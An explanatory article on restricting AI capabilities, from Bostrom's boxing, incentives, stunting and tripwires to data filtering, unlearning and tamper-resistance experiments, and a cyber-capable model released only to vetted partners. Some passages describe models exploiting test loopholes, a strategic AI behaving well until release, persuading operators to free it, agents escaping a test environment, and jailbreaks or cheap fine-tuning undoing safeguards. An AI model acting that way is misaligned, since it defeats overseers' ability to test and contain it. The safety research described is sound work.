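# Restricting what AI systems can do: methods, who sets the limits, and the same reasoning applied to people

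## What capability restriction is and where a limit can be placed

Capability restriction is a way of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer by limiting what it can do, or what people may do with it, whatever goals the system or its users have. A developer might keep texts about dangerous viruses out of a model's training, cut an AI program off from the internet, or sell a powerful model only to customers it has vetted. Governments take the same approach when they control who may buy the chips that AI runs on.

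Capability restriction addresses a problem that developers have not solved in any other way. A system may be able to do great harm, and nobody can confirm that the goals it acquired in training will not lead it to do so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. Good goals would not be enough to prevent such misuse, because a model that faithfully serves its user will also serve a user who wants a weapon.

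### Capability control and motivation selection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which concerns machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom starts from economists' principal–agent problem. John Danaher, explaining the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer cannot see how many houses the agent visited, and the agent, who will not live there, mainly wants the fee. The builders of an AI are in a similar position, but Bostrom thinks the decisive difference is that they learn little from watching how their agent behaves, because a sufficiently strategic system would behave well for as long as people were still deciding whether to release it.

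That leaves two families of methods. Motivation selection shapes what the system tries to do, for example by giving it rules to follow or having it work out what its makers would approve of on reflection. Capability control limits what the system can do, and Bostrom lists four ways to do this: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

Boxing confines the system. Bostrom's boxed machine has no robotic arms or network connection, and it exchanges only typed text with its operators. In the strictest version, it may answer only yes or no. Even then, a computer might produce radio waves just through the pattern of activity in its circuits, so Bostrom would surround it with metal mesh. A gap this easy to overlook suggests there are others. The operators are also a weak point, since a clever system may persuade them to let it out. Confinement has also failed in practice. In July 2026, AI agents,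 which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, got out of a test environment at OpenAI.

Incentives leave the system free to act but arrange its surroundings so that it does better by cooperating. A charitable foundation obeys the law even if its founder failed to give it the right purpose, because the state could fine it or close it. For an AI, Bostrom imagines reward tokens, which are secret numbers that the system values above everything else. Its operators hand them out one at a time while it behaves and destroy them if it tries to seize them. Suppose the first token provides 99% of all the satisfaction the system could ever get, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than 1%, then rebelling is the worse choice. It increases the risk of losing 99% of the satisfaction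 still available in order to secure the last 1%, most of which the system would probably get by cooperating.

The scheme can fail if the system doubts that its operators will deliver the tokens, or if the operators cannot tell good results from bad ones. Fines and courts restrain only an agent that is weaker than the state. Danaher, in the IEET account, finds the whole category confusing because it overlaps with motivation selection. The objection seems fair for tokens, which work only if the builders have already given the system a desire for them.

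Stunting weakens the system itself. Its builders might run it on slow hardware, give it little memory, or let it learn about only one narrow field. Bostrom saw a dilemma here that recurs in almost every modern attempt at restriction. A system stunted too little may still be clever enough to get around its handicaps, while one stunted too much is just ordinary software, safe but useless, and somebody else sets off the dangerous development a little later. Narrow data also gives only limited protection, because a very intelligent system with nothing but records of peptide chemistry could infer from them what instruments chemists have, how those instruments are made, and something about the society that ran the studies.

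One possible way out of the dilemma is to lower a single ability and leave the rest alone. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter from December 2014, asked whether the variety of an AI's abilities would make stunting easier or harder. One reader thought it would be harder, by analogy with stimulant drugs, which people take to sharpen their minds but which also disturb appetite and mood. Another thought that being able to adjust many abilities separately would make it easier to find the right combination. Developers who try to remove knowledge of weapons from an otherwise capable model are in effect assuming the second view is correct.

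A tripwire is a test that shuts the system down when it detects something forbidden. Bostrom's example is a fake internet socket placed beside a machine that should have no reason to go online. Trying to use the socket shuts the machine down. Other tripwires would measure ability and pause the project if the system improved faster than its builders expected. The value of a tripwire depends on how people respond to it. If managers in a hurry make a token change and switch the system back on, even a tripwire that worked as designed has added no safety.

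Bostrom regarded such methods as mostly temporary aids during development, while researchers learn how to give a system acceptable goals. The main reason, according to *Superintelligence 13*, is that a restricted AI does nothing to stop a less careful developer from building an unrestricted one. The post also allows that this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted system might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. It compares capability control with slowing down AI research, a separate strategy that Joe Carlsmith calls capability restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Capability restraint concerns the pace and direction of AI development as a whole, while capability restriction concerns what a given system can or may do.

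Some of the book's readers thought the worry was exaggerated. The reviewer Brian Clegg, quoted in the post, objected that people could always pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers simply to reprogram an AI whose decisions they disliked. Both replies are reasonable when one operator runs one system and notices the problem in time, but much less so once there are copies on thousands of computers in many countries. A political scientist commenting on the post made the related complaint that the word "we" hides the fact that rival states, and even rival agencies within one state, will take different amounts of care. So it matters who can shut a system down, and for current models that depends on where the limit is placed.

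### Six places for a limit

A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. They record the strengths of the connections between simple processing units in a neural network. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller set of data, which might teach the model to interpret medical scans or to decline certain requests. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, and offers the whole system to customers.

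The earliest place for a limit is the training data. A developer can remove a dangerous subject from it before pretraining begins. This is a modern form of stunting, and it poses the same dilemma. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that the data that help a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a pathogen. Such knowledge is called "dual use" because it serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. Only the developer has real control at this point, because outsiders rarely see the training data, even when the developer publishes the finished model.

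After training, the developer can still alter the weights. Unlearning is meant to erase a chosen piece of knowledge from the model, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may bring it back. Developers more often train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This is motivation selection rather than capability restriction, because the model keeps the ability and only its behaviour changes. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the refusal training.

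The larger decision about weights is who gets a copy. A company can keep them on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can publish them, which makes the model "open-weight", so anyone can download it, run it and fine-tune it. Open weights let researchers examine the model for flaws, small teams adapt it to minority languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own computers. But the developer cannot take the release back. Removing the files from the websites that host them stops casual users, but a determined person can find or keep another copy. Anyone who has the weights and adequate hardware can then decide what the model may do. Open models also weaken the limits companies place on closed ones. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so an ability that one company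 withholds may be available for download some months later.

A developer who keeps the weights can put safeguards around the model. The most common is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks or redirects those it rates as dangerous. Another is the sandbox, the everyday version of Bostrom's box, which might stop an agent from posting to the internet or editing files. Sandboxes are of little use when the job requires acting in the outside world. Classifiers have to withstand jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and they have done so with mixed results. Bengio and colleagues compared developers' own figures for one type of attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Across models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that worked within ten attempts fell but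 remained relatively high. A firm that builds a service on someone else's model can also add its own filters and give the system fewer permissions.

A limit can also be placed on the list of users, which restricts who has access without changing the model. A developer can check identities, offer stronger abilities only to vetted groups (known as trusted access), or release a model in stages to larger and larger groups. The developer normally decides who is on the list, though a government can demand a say. Whoever decides has to judge strangers on limited evidence, so some legitimate users will be denied access.

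Contracts limit use without changing the model or the list. Terms of service and licences set out what a customer may do, and even a downloadable model can carry restrictions, as Meta's Llama models do. Customers large enough to bargain can influence these terms. Enforcement depends heavily on where the model runs. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use and cut off an account, but one that has shared the weights may never learn of a breach.

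Of the places where a limit can be set, computing power is the furthest from any particular model. Pretraining needs so many chips that whoever controls their supply can influence who trains a leading model. This gives national governments a form of control that they mostly lack over data and weights. Computing power is also where people most often propose an international body, with a cap on the computation any developer may use. However, a limit on training runs alone would not cover every source of improvement. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra computation while the model is in use.

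Private companies therefore control most of the places where a limit can be set. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from a Beijing-based international organisation, recommends that responsibility follow each actor's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. By that rule, developers currently carry most of the responsibility, and few governments look ready to take over much of it. Of the 24 countries the study assessed on public information up to August 2026, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for constraining permissions and controlling deployment. The World Internet Conference also proposes shared testing, verification and incident reporting at the international level. Governments could use these to learn when a limit was necessary, but someone would still have to impose it.

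### Four questions about any limit

Restrictions that look alike can differ greatly in what they require of people. Four questions help distinguish them: what is limited, who decides, on what criterion, and how someone can challenge or lift the limit. The same questions apply to restrictions on a person, such as a citizen whom others consider too powerful or a voter whom they consider incompetent.

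A restriction may limit an ability, access to it, or a particular use. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model affects vaccine researchers as much as terrorists, while a list of approved users affects only people who are not on it. The party with the technical means to impose a limit does not always have the right to do so. For example, a government may claim the decision even though a company controls the model's weights.

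Criteria vary in how much proof they require. Under the safety policies that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and adds protections if it has. The companies that strengthened their safeguards in 2025 acted on less proof, because they could not rule out that their models were dangerous. This is probably the sensible rule for a machine when the tests are weak, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the limit removed.

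That makes the fourth question more than a matter of procedure. A developer who withholds a model can release it next month if the fears turn out to be groundless, but cannot withdraw the weights after publishing them. This is a good reason to begin with the tighter limit, but a weaker reason to keep it. Vaccine researchers who lose access are worse off for as long as the restriction lasts, and they need someone to appeal to and some evidence that would support their case.

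## Training a model without dangerous biology

Data filtering means removing a subject from the training data before pretraining, and most of the careful public tests of it concern biology and medicine. It matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove the other safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. If a model never learned the dangerous material, fine-tuning has to teach it that material from scratch, which should take longer than bringing out knowledge it already has.

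Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning it takes to restore an ability that a developer removed or never let the model learn. On the evidence so far, filtering the training data is much more durable than the usual methods of removing knowledge after training. But someone who already has the right texts can easily undo it.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest openly documented test. The researchers, mainly at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, tried to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones. They did not work with real weapons information. They measured the proxy knowledge with multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), whose topics range from the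 history of biological weapons to the engineered viruses used in gene therapy. At least two experts checked every question, and the benchmark excludes any that an expert flagged as sensitive.

The team first built a blocklist by having a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. About 91.6% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. Looking up words takes so little computation that this step needed no specialised chips.

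A blocklist also catches a lot of harmless text, since a word such as "pathogen" appears in articles on kitchen hygiene as well as virology papers. The full pipeline therefore sends each flagged document to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier estimates the probability that a document contains proxy knowledge, and the pipeline drops documents that score above a set threshold. This review took 0.83% of the computation used to train the main model.

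The team did not always use both steps. Its strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter was identical during pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. The researchers chose to err on the side of removing too much, so for most of training both filters discarded flagged documents without a closer look.

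They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering left less text, so they trained the filtered models on some of it twice to reach the same total as the unfiltered one.

The multiple-choice test could overstate a model's knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. To correct for this, the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but better than a model given circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of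 harmful text. The team found no damage from filtering to the models' general knowledge or common sense.

Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the biothreat documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and the models resisted the attack throughout. The team stopped there, so the test doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the knowledge. Harmless fine-tuning matters too, because companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

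This is a large improvement on earlier methods, but still a small obstacle. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would cost about $50, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who had suitable texts and knew how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They put more weight on the difficulty of obtaining the texts, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. That seems plausible, but nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be for fine-tuning on it to work.

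Filtered models have a more basic weakness that can be exploited without fine-tuning. They can still use information supplied in the prompt, even if they never learned it in training. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking did prevent this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking held up best across the attacks as a whole. No combination of protections withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text.

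O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the relevant text could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is a fair answer for a single fact, but a weaker one when a model can search many documents and work out how they fit together, which people increasingly use AI agents to do.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology in the final stage of training, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the false documents often raised its score, perhaps because the model learned what correct biology answers tend to look like.

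### Filtering single words

Filtering training data by document is imprecise. An article about genetically modified crops may contain two sentences on vaccines, and a filter has to keep or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any real skill with dangerous biology, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed for a model that was bad at medicine but still good at biology, a very closely related subject.

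To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features, and picked out the features that respond to medical concepts. Tokens that strongly activated these features counted as medical, as did some of their neighbours. Running the tool on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier to label the rest.

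They tried two ways of handling a medical token. In loss masking, the model reads the token as part of the sentence, but training never rewards it for predicting that token. Removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model does not see it. Removal leaves many gaps in some sentences but hides more from the model.

Their main measure is compute slowdown. Researchers usually score a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. Take a filtered model, note its loss on medical text, and ask how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's training computation divided by that amount:

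compute slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens caused a slowdown of about 7,000-fold. If the filtered model took a week to train, an unfiltered model on the same machines would have become equally good at medicine in about a minute and a half. Filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, so the unfiltered model would have needed between five and six hours. The slowdown grew with every increase in model size because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones.

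Other tests gave similar results. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. When asked the kind of health question people type into a search engine, one model began its answer, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

However, the figure of 7,000 describes how weak the model is on release and gives little indication of how long it stays weak. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to catch up as one treated with the leading unlearning method. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. Even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective. In a large enough model, a stricter threshold could make up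 for a poor classifier, but it somewhat weakened the model's other capabilities.

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to understand a subject before it can refuse to discuss it. Earlier work on toxic language supported this objection. Longpre and colleagues (2024), Maini and colleagues (2025) and others found that models that had seen less abusive text in pretraining were harder to train to respond properly to it.

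Rathi and Radford got a different result with medicine when they trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and ordinary questions no more often. Loss masking did slightly worse than no filtering. The model trained on filtered documents failed to learn the distinction and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

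Rathi and Radford argue that their results are compatible with the earlier ones. A model that has never trained on medical words can recognise them as unfamiliar, but abusive text mostly consists of familiar words, so the model has to judge how people are using them. If they are right, filtered models should be bad at telling one medical field from another, and the models did struggle to separate papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse medicine altogether, but probably not to help with neurology and refuse the rest. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, and not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything.

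### Unlearning after training

A developer who has already trained the model can't use filtering and has to use unlearning instead. Researchers usually compare unlearning methods against Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which came from the WMDP project.

As a network processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its representation. RMU needs a collection of texts to forget and another to retain. It fine-tunes the model towards two goals at once. On the first collection, it pushes the representations towards a fixed random direction, so that later layers receive noise. On the second, it keeps them close to what they were before. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the objective in this form:

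total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens in the texts to forget

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens in the texts to retain

Here h(t) is the representation of token t in the model being trained, and h₀(t) is its representation in an unmodified copy. The vector u is the random direction, and c scales it. The double bars measure distance, so each loss is zero when the representations match their targets. Raising α protects general ability but weakens forgetting.

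This kind of treatment can greatly reduce a model's score on dangerous biology questions with little loss of general knowledge, but results vary between models. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes an early version that pushed representations towards those of a novice instead of in a random direction. It cut one 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57%. Atil and colleagues tried RMU on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and combined forgetting and general ability into one score. RMU clearly raised this score for one model but hardly changed it for the other three. It also did little to reduce toxic language, which needed a separate objective.

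The effects are easy to reverse because RMU mostly disrupts the use of knowledge and leaves much of the knowledge in the weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain this through the gradient, the calculation that determines which way training changes each weight and by how much. Unlearning makes the model less likely to produce a forbidden answer, but it does not limit the gradient that forbidden text would create in later training. Two models can therefore give identical answers even though one would relearn the subject much faster than the other.

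Li and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors, which their model had never seen. They applied RMU using some of the facts and then trained the model on different facts about the same authors. The model's score for how readily it reproduced those facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.032 to 0.257. They could also predict which parts of the network would change most during relearning. Blocking updates to the top tenth of these parts reduced the gain by 24%, so they contribute to relearning, but most of it happened without changing them.

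An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model to recover a forgotten fact. They could ask about its consequences instead. Suppose a developer has made a model forget that a certain man was a citizen of France. The model may fail to name his country but still name the right continent. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built six kinds of indirect, multi-step question and tested them on three models, each treated with six unlearning methods.

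How much a model seemed to have forgotten depended heavily on the type of question. One method cut an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 63.5% on questions that follow a simple chain of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. A few methods made the model better at some kinds of question. Qian and colleagues then applied three known recovery techniques that give the model no new information. On the same model after RMU, these recovered between 59% and 74% of the answers to direct questions and between 60% and 76% of those to multi-step questions. Another method resisted recovery far better but halved the model's score on a general reasoning test.

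These tests used general knowledge and the Harry Potter books, so they are only indirect evidence about biology. They do support Bostrom's worry that a capable system can infer what its makers left out from the information it still has. Filtering does not rule this out either, and the problem will probably become more serious as models get better at reasoning.

### Suppressing a subject while the model learns

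Two newer methods act during pretraining but do more than withhold text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) calculate that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98% of hazardous text, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A more selective filter would remove less harmless biology but miss more of the dangerous kind.

Their solution is knowledge localization, which confines what the model learns about a subject to a small part of the network so that the developer can delete that part later. Each layer of the network consists mainly of attention heads and hidden units. In their biology test, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer. They then sorted the training text into three groups. Training on text labelled as biology changed only the reserved part. For some of the text labelled as safe, they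 switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained on the remaining text normally. After training, they deleted the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

The advantage is that this method tolerates some mislabelled text. Once the reserved part has become good at biology, a biology article that wasn't labelled as biology mostly changes that part, even though nothing forces it to. Shilov and colleagues measured how much learning leaks into the rest of the model by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in two languages. They deliberately left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

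The biology test used a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, localization left the model with less biology knowledge than filtering did, but it made training about 5% to 6% less efficient. Localization was no harder to undo than a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. In both cases, it took 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 85 million after a narrower filter and 13 million after RMU. Shilov and colleagues expect that localization, like filtering, can be circumvented by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt.

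Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, aimed directly at durability. They again used medicine as the subject. First they filtered out the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens. They then kept the most medical quarter of what they had removed and used it to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting this text. The rule for a suppression step is:

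θₛ₊₁ = Update(θₛ, ∇L(θₛ); c·ηₜ)

θ stands for all the model's weights, and s counts the suppression steps taken in a row, of which there was only one at a time in the main experiments. L is the loss on the medical text with its sign reversed, so that reducing L means predicting the text less well. ∇L is the gradient of L, and Update is the algorithm that turns a gradient into new weights. The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of an ordinary step at that point in training, and c makes the suppression step larger or smaller. In the simplest case, an ordinary step subtracts ηₜ times the gradient of the loss, while a suppression step adds c·ηₜ times the gradient of the medical loss. Glarou and Jaggi set c to 5 for most of their models and 3 for the largest.

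Training in reverse on a finished model tends to damage its general abilities. Here the damage was limited, possibly because the ordinary training steps in between kept restoring the model's other abilities. Training algorithms keep a running record of recent gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for the two kinds of step. With a shared record, the model scored far lower on medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra drop disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so a very low score at release can be a poor guide to tamper resistance. The shared record also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

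With separate records, the largest model (1.03 billion parameters) needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model. It needed 0.10 million after document filtering alone, 0.15 million after RMU and 0.23 million after token filtering. The advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. General ability hardly changed, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than after document filtering alone. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning, the model ended up doing as well on medical questions as the token-filtered model. The suppression therefore delayed relearning, and the length of the delay depends on the test used.

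### Comparing the figures

Filtering withstood 300 million tokens in one experiment and failed after 100,000 in another. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in almost every respect that matters.

| Experiment | Parameters | Subject | What counts as recovery | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology close to weapons | Correct answers to test questions | Filtering: still resisting at 305 million |
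| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology in Wikipedia | Predicting biology articles as well as an unfiltered model | Filtering: 85–92 million; localization: 92 million; RMU: 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | Filtering: 0.10 million; DETER: 2.09 million |

The size of the training run explains part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion for their largest model. As a share of pretraining, the gap is about 100-fold, down from about 3,000-fold.

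Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each experiment decided that a model had recovered. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting tokens when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, which had been trained on educational web pages and lacked expert medical knowledge. Fine-tuning on medical papers also teaches a model how such papers are written, which improves its predictions before it has learned much medicine. Answering specialised questions about viruses is a harder standard, which O'Brien and colleagues never saw their models meet. Token counts are therefore useful for comparing methods within one experiment but nearly meaningless for comparing results across experiments. Glarou and Jaggi call their budgets small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's pretraining.

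Monetary costs are easier to compare, but the results are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from sentences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for many laboratories to run.

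Filtering made the models worse with viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was bigger in larger models, but it was very uneven. In the largest model, a single family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect bigger models better. For now, though, someone with the data and the skill to use it could undo the filtering in models like these on a modest budget.

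### Who decides what a model never learns

The developer decides what to leave out of training, usually before anyone outside the company has seen the model. That decision applies to every later user, including biologists with legitimate work to do. A company that hosts a model can lift a block on a user's account, but lifting it won't restore knowledge that is missing from the weights.

For a biologist using an open model, the closest thing to an appeal is fine-tuning. A university group with a hundred dollars and a good collection of virology papers could try to teach the model what it lacks. Tamper resistance therefore hinders legitimate users too. If a method made relearning twenty times as expensive, the university would face the same increase, although it could probably get the papers more easily than a malicious user could. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that adding material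 after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start.

Developers who don't release their model's weights have more options. Localization produces two models from one training run, a complete one before the deletion and a restricted one after it, and the developer could offer the complete model to medical or biosecurity researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest something similar for filtering. They found that most of its effect comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later without starting again. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a filtered model and a database of the missing knowledge, so that the model's ability to learn from its prompt becomes an advantage. In all three proposals, the developer decides whom to trust.

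The developer also decides which knowledge counts as dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes questions on chemical weapons, but its unlearning experiments did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because the damage to general ability might have outweighed the benefit. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work at all where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as in computer security. This matters for any attempt to reduce a commercial model's hacking ability during training.

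Outsiders cannot easily check these choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, how they had removed it, or how they had judged the result. In February 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading laboratories used basic filtering as part of their safety work. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues found that the documents published with new models still often left out how much data the developer had filtered. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the larger version of which had more than 3 million downloads a month. Without more detail, they could not say why filtering had failed there and worked elsewhere.

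Makers of specialised biology models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, which works with genomes, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. A biologist can tell from such a description that the model is unsuited to work on what was excluded. Someone who finds a general-purpose chatbot strangely weak on viruses usually can't tell whether the company removed the subject on purpose, removed it by accident along with something else, or built a model that is bad at virology.

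## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two levels of access

A developer that leaves a dangerous skill in a model can still limit who uses it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found in spring 2026 that a new model was better than all but the most skilled people at breaking into software. Over the next few months it withheld that model from the public, tried to weaken another in training, and sold a third at two levels of access.

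### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Mythos Preview could also write exploits (programs that turn a flaw into an attack), often without human guidance.

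Defenders need much the same skill, because they must find a flaw before they can fix it. Project Glasswing was meant to give them a head start. Anthropic offered the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software.

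Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The slow part was now confirming each flaw, telling the people who maintain the software, and writing and distributing a repair, so the head start helped only to the extent that defenders finished those repairs.

The head start was also short, and few organisations got it. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so Bostrom's worry about less careful developers applied here too. Withholding Mythos Preview made sense as a way to gain some months, and Anthropic presented it as little more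 than that.

### Weakening one skill in training

Soon after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model for the general public. During training, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability, which means reducing it without weakening other abilities. Casper and colleagues left open whether data filtering could do this. One reason to doubt it is that Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in programming and reasoning, the abilities most customers pay for.

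Opus 4.7's system card, the long test report that Anthropic publishes with a major release, compares the model with its predecessor and with Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the AI commentator thezvi, gives the main figures. Cybench is an older test that leading models have almost mastered. In CyberGym, a model tries to reproduce known flaws from a short description. In the Firefox test, the model receives known browser crashes and tries to turn one into a working exploit.

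| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |

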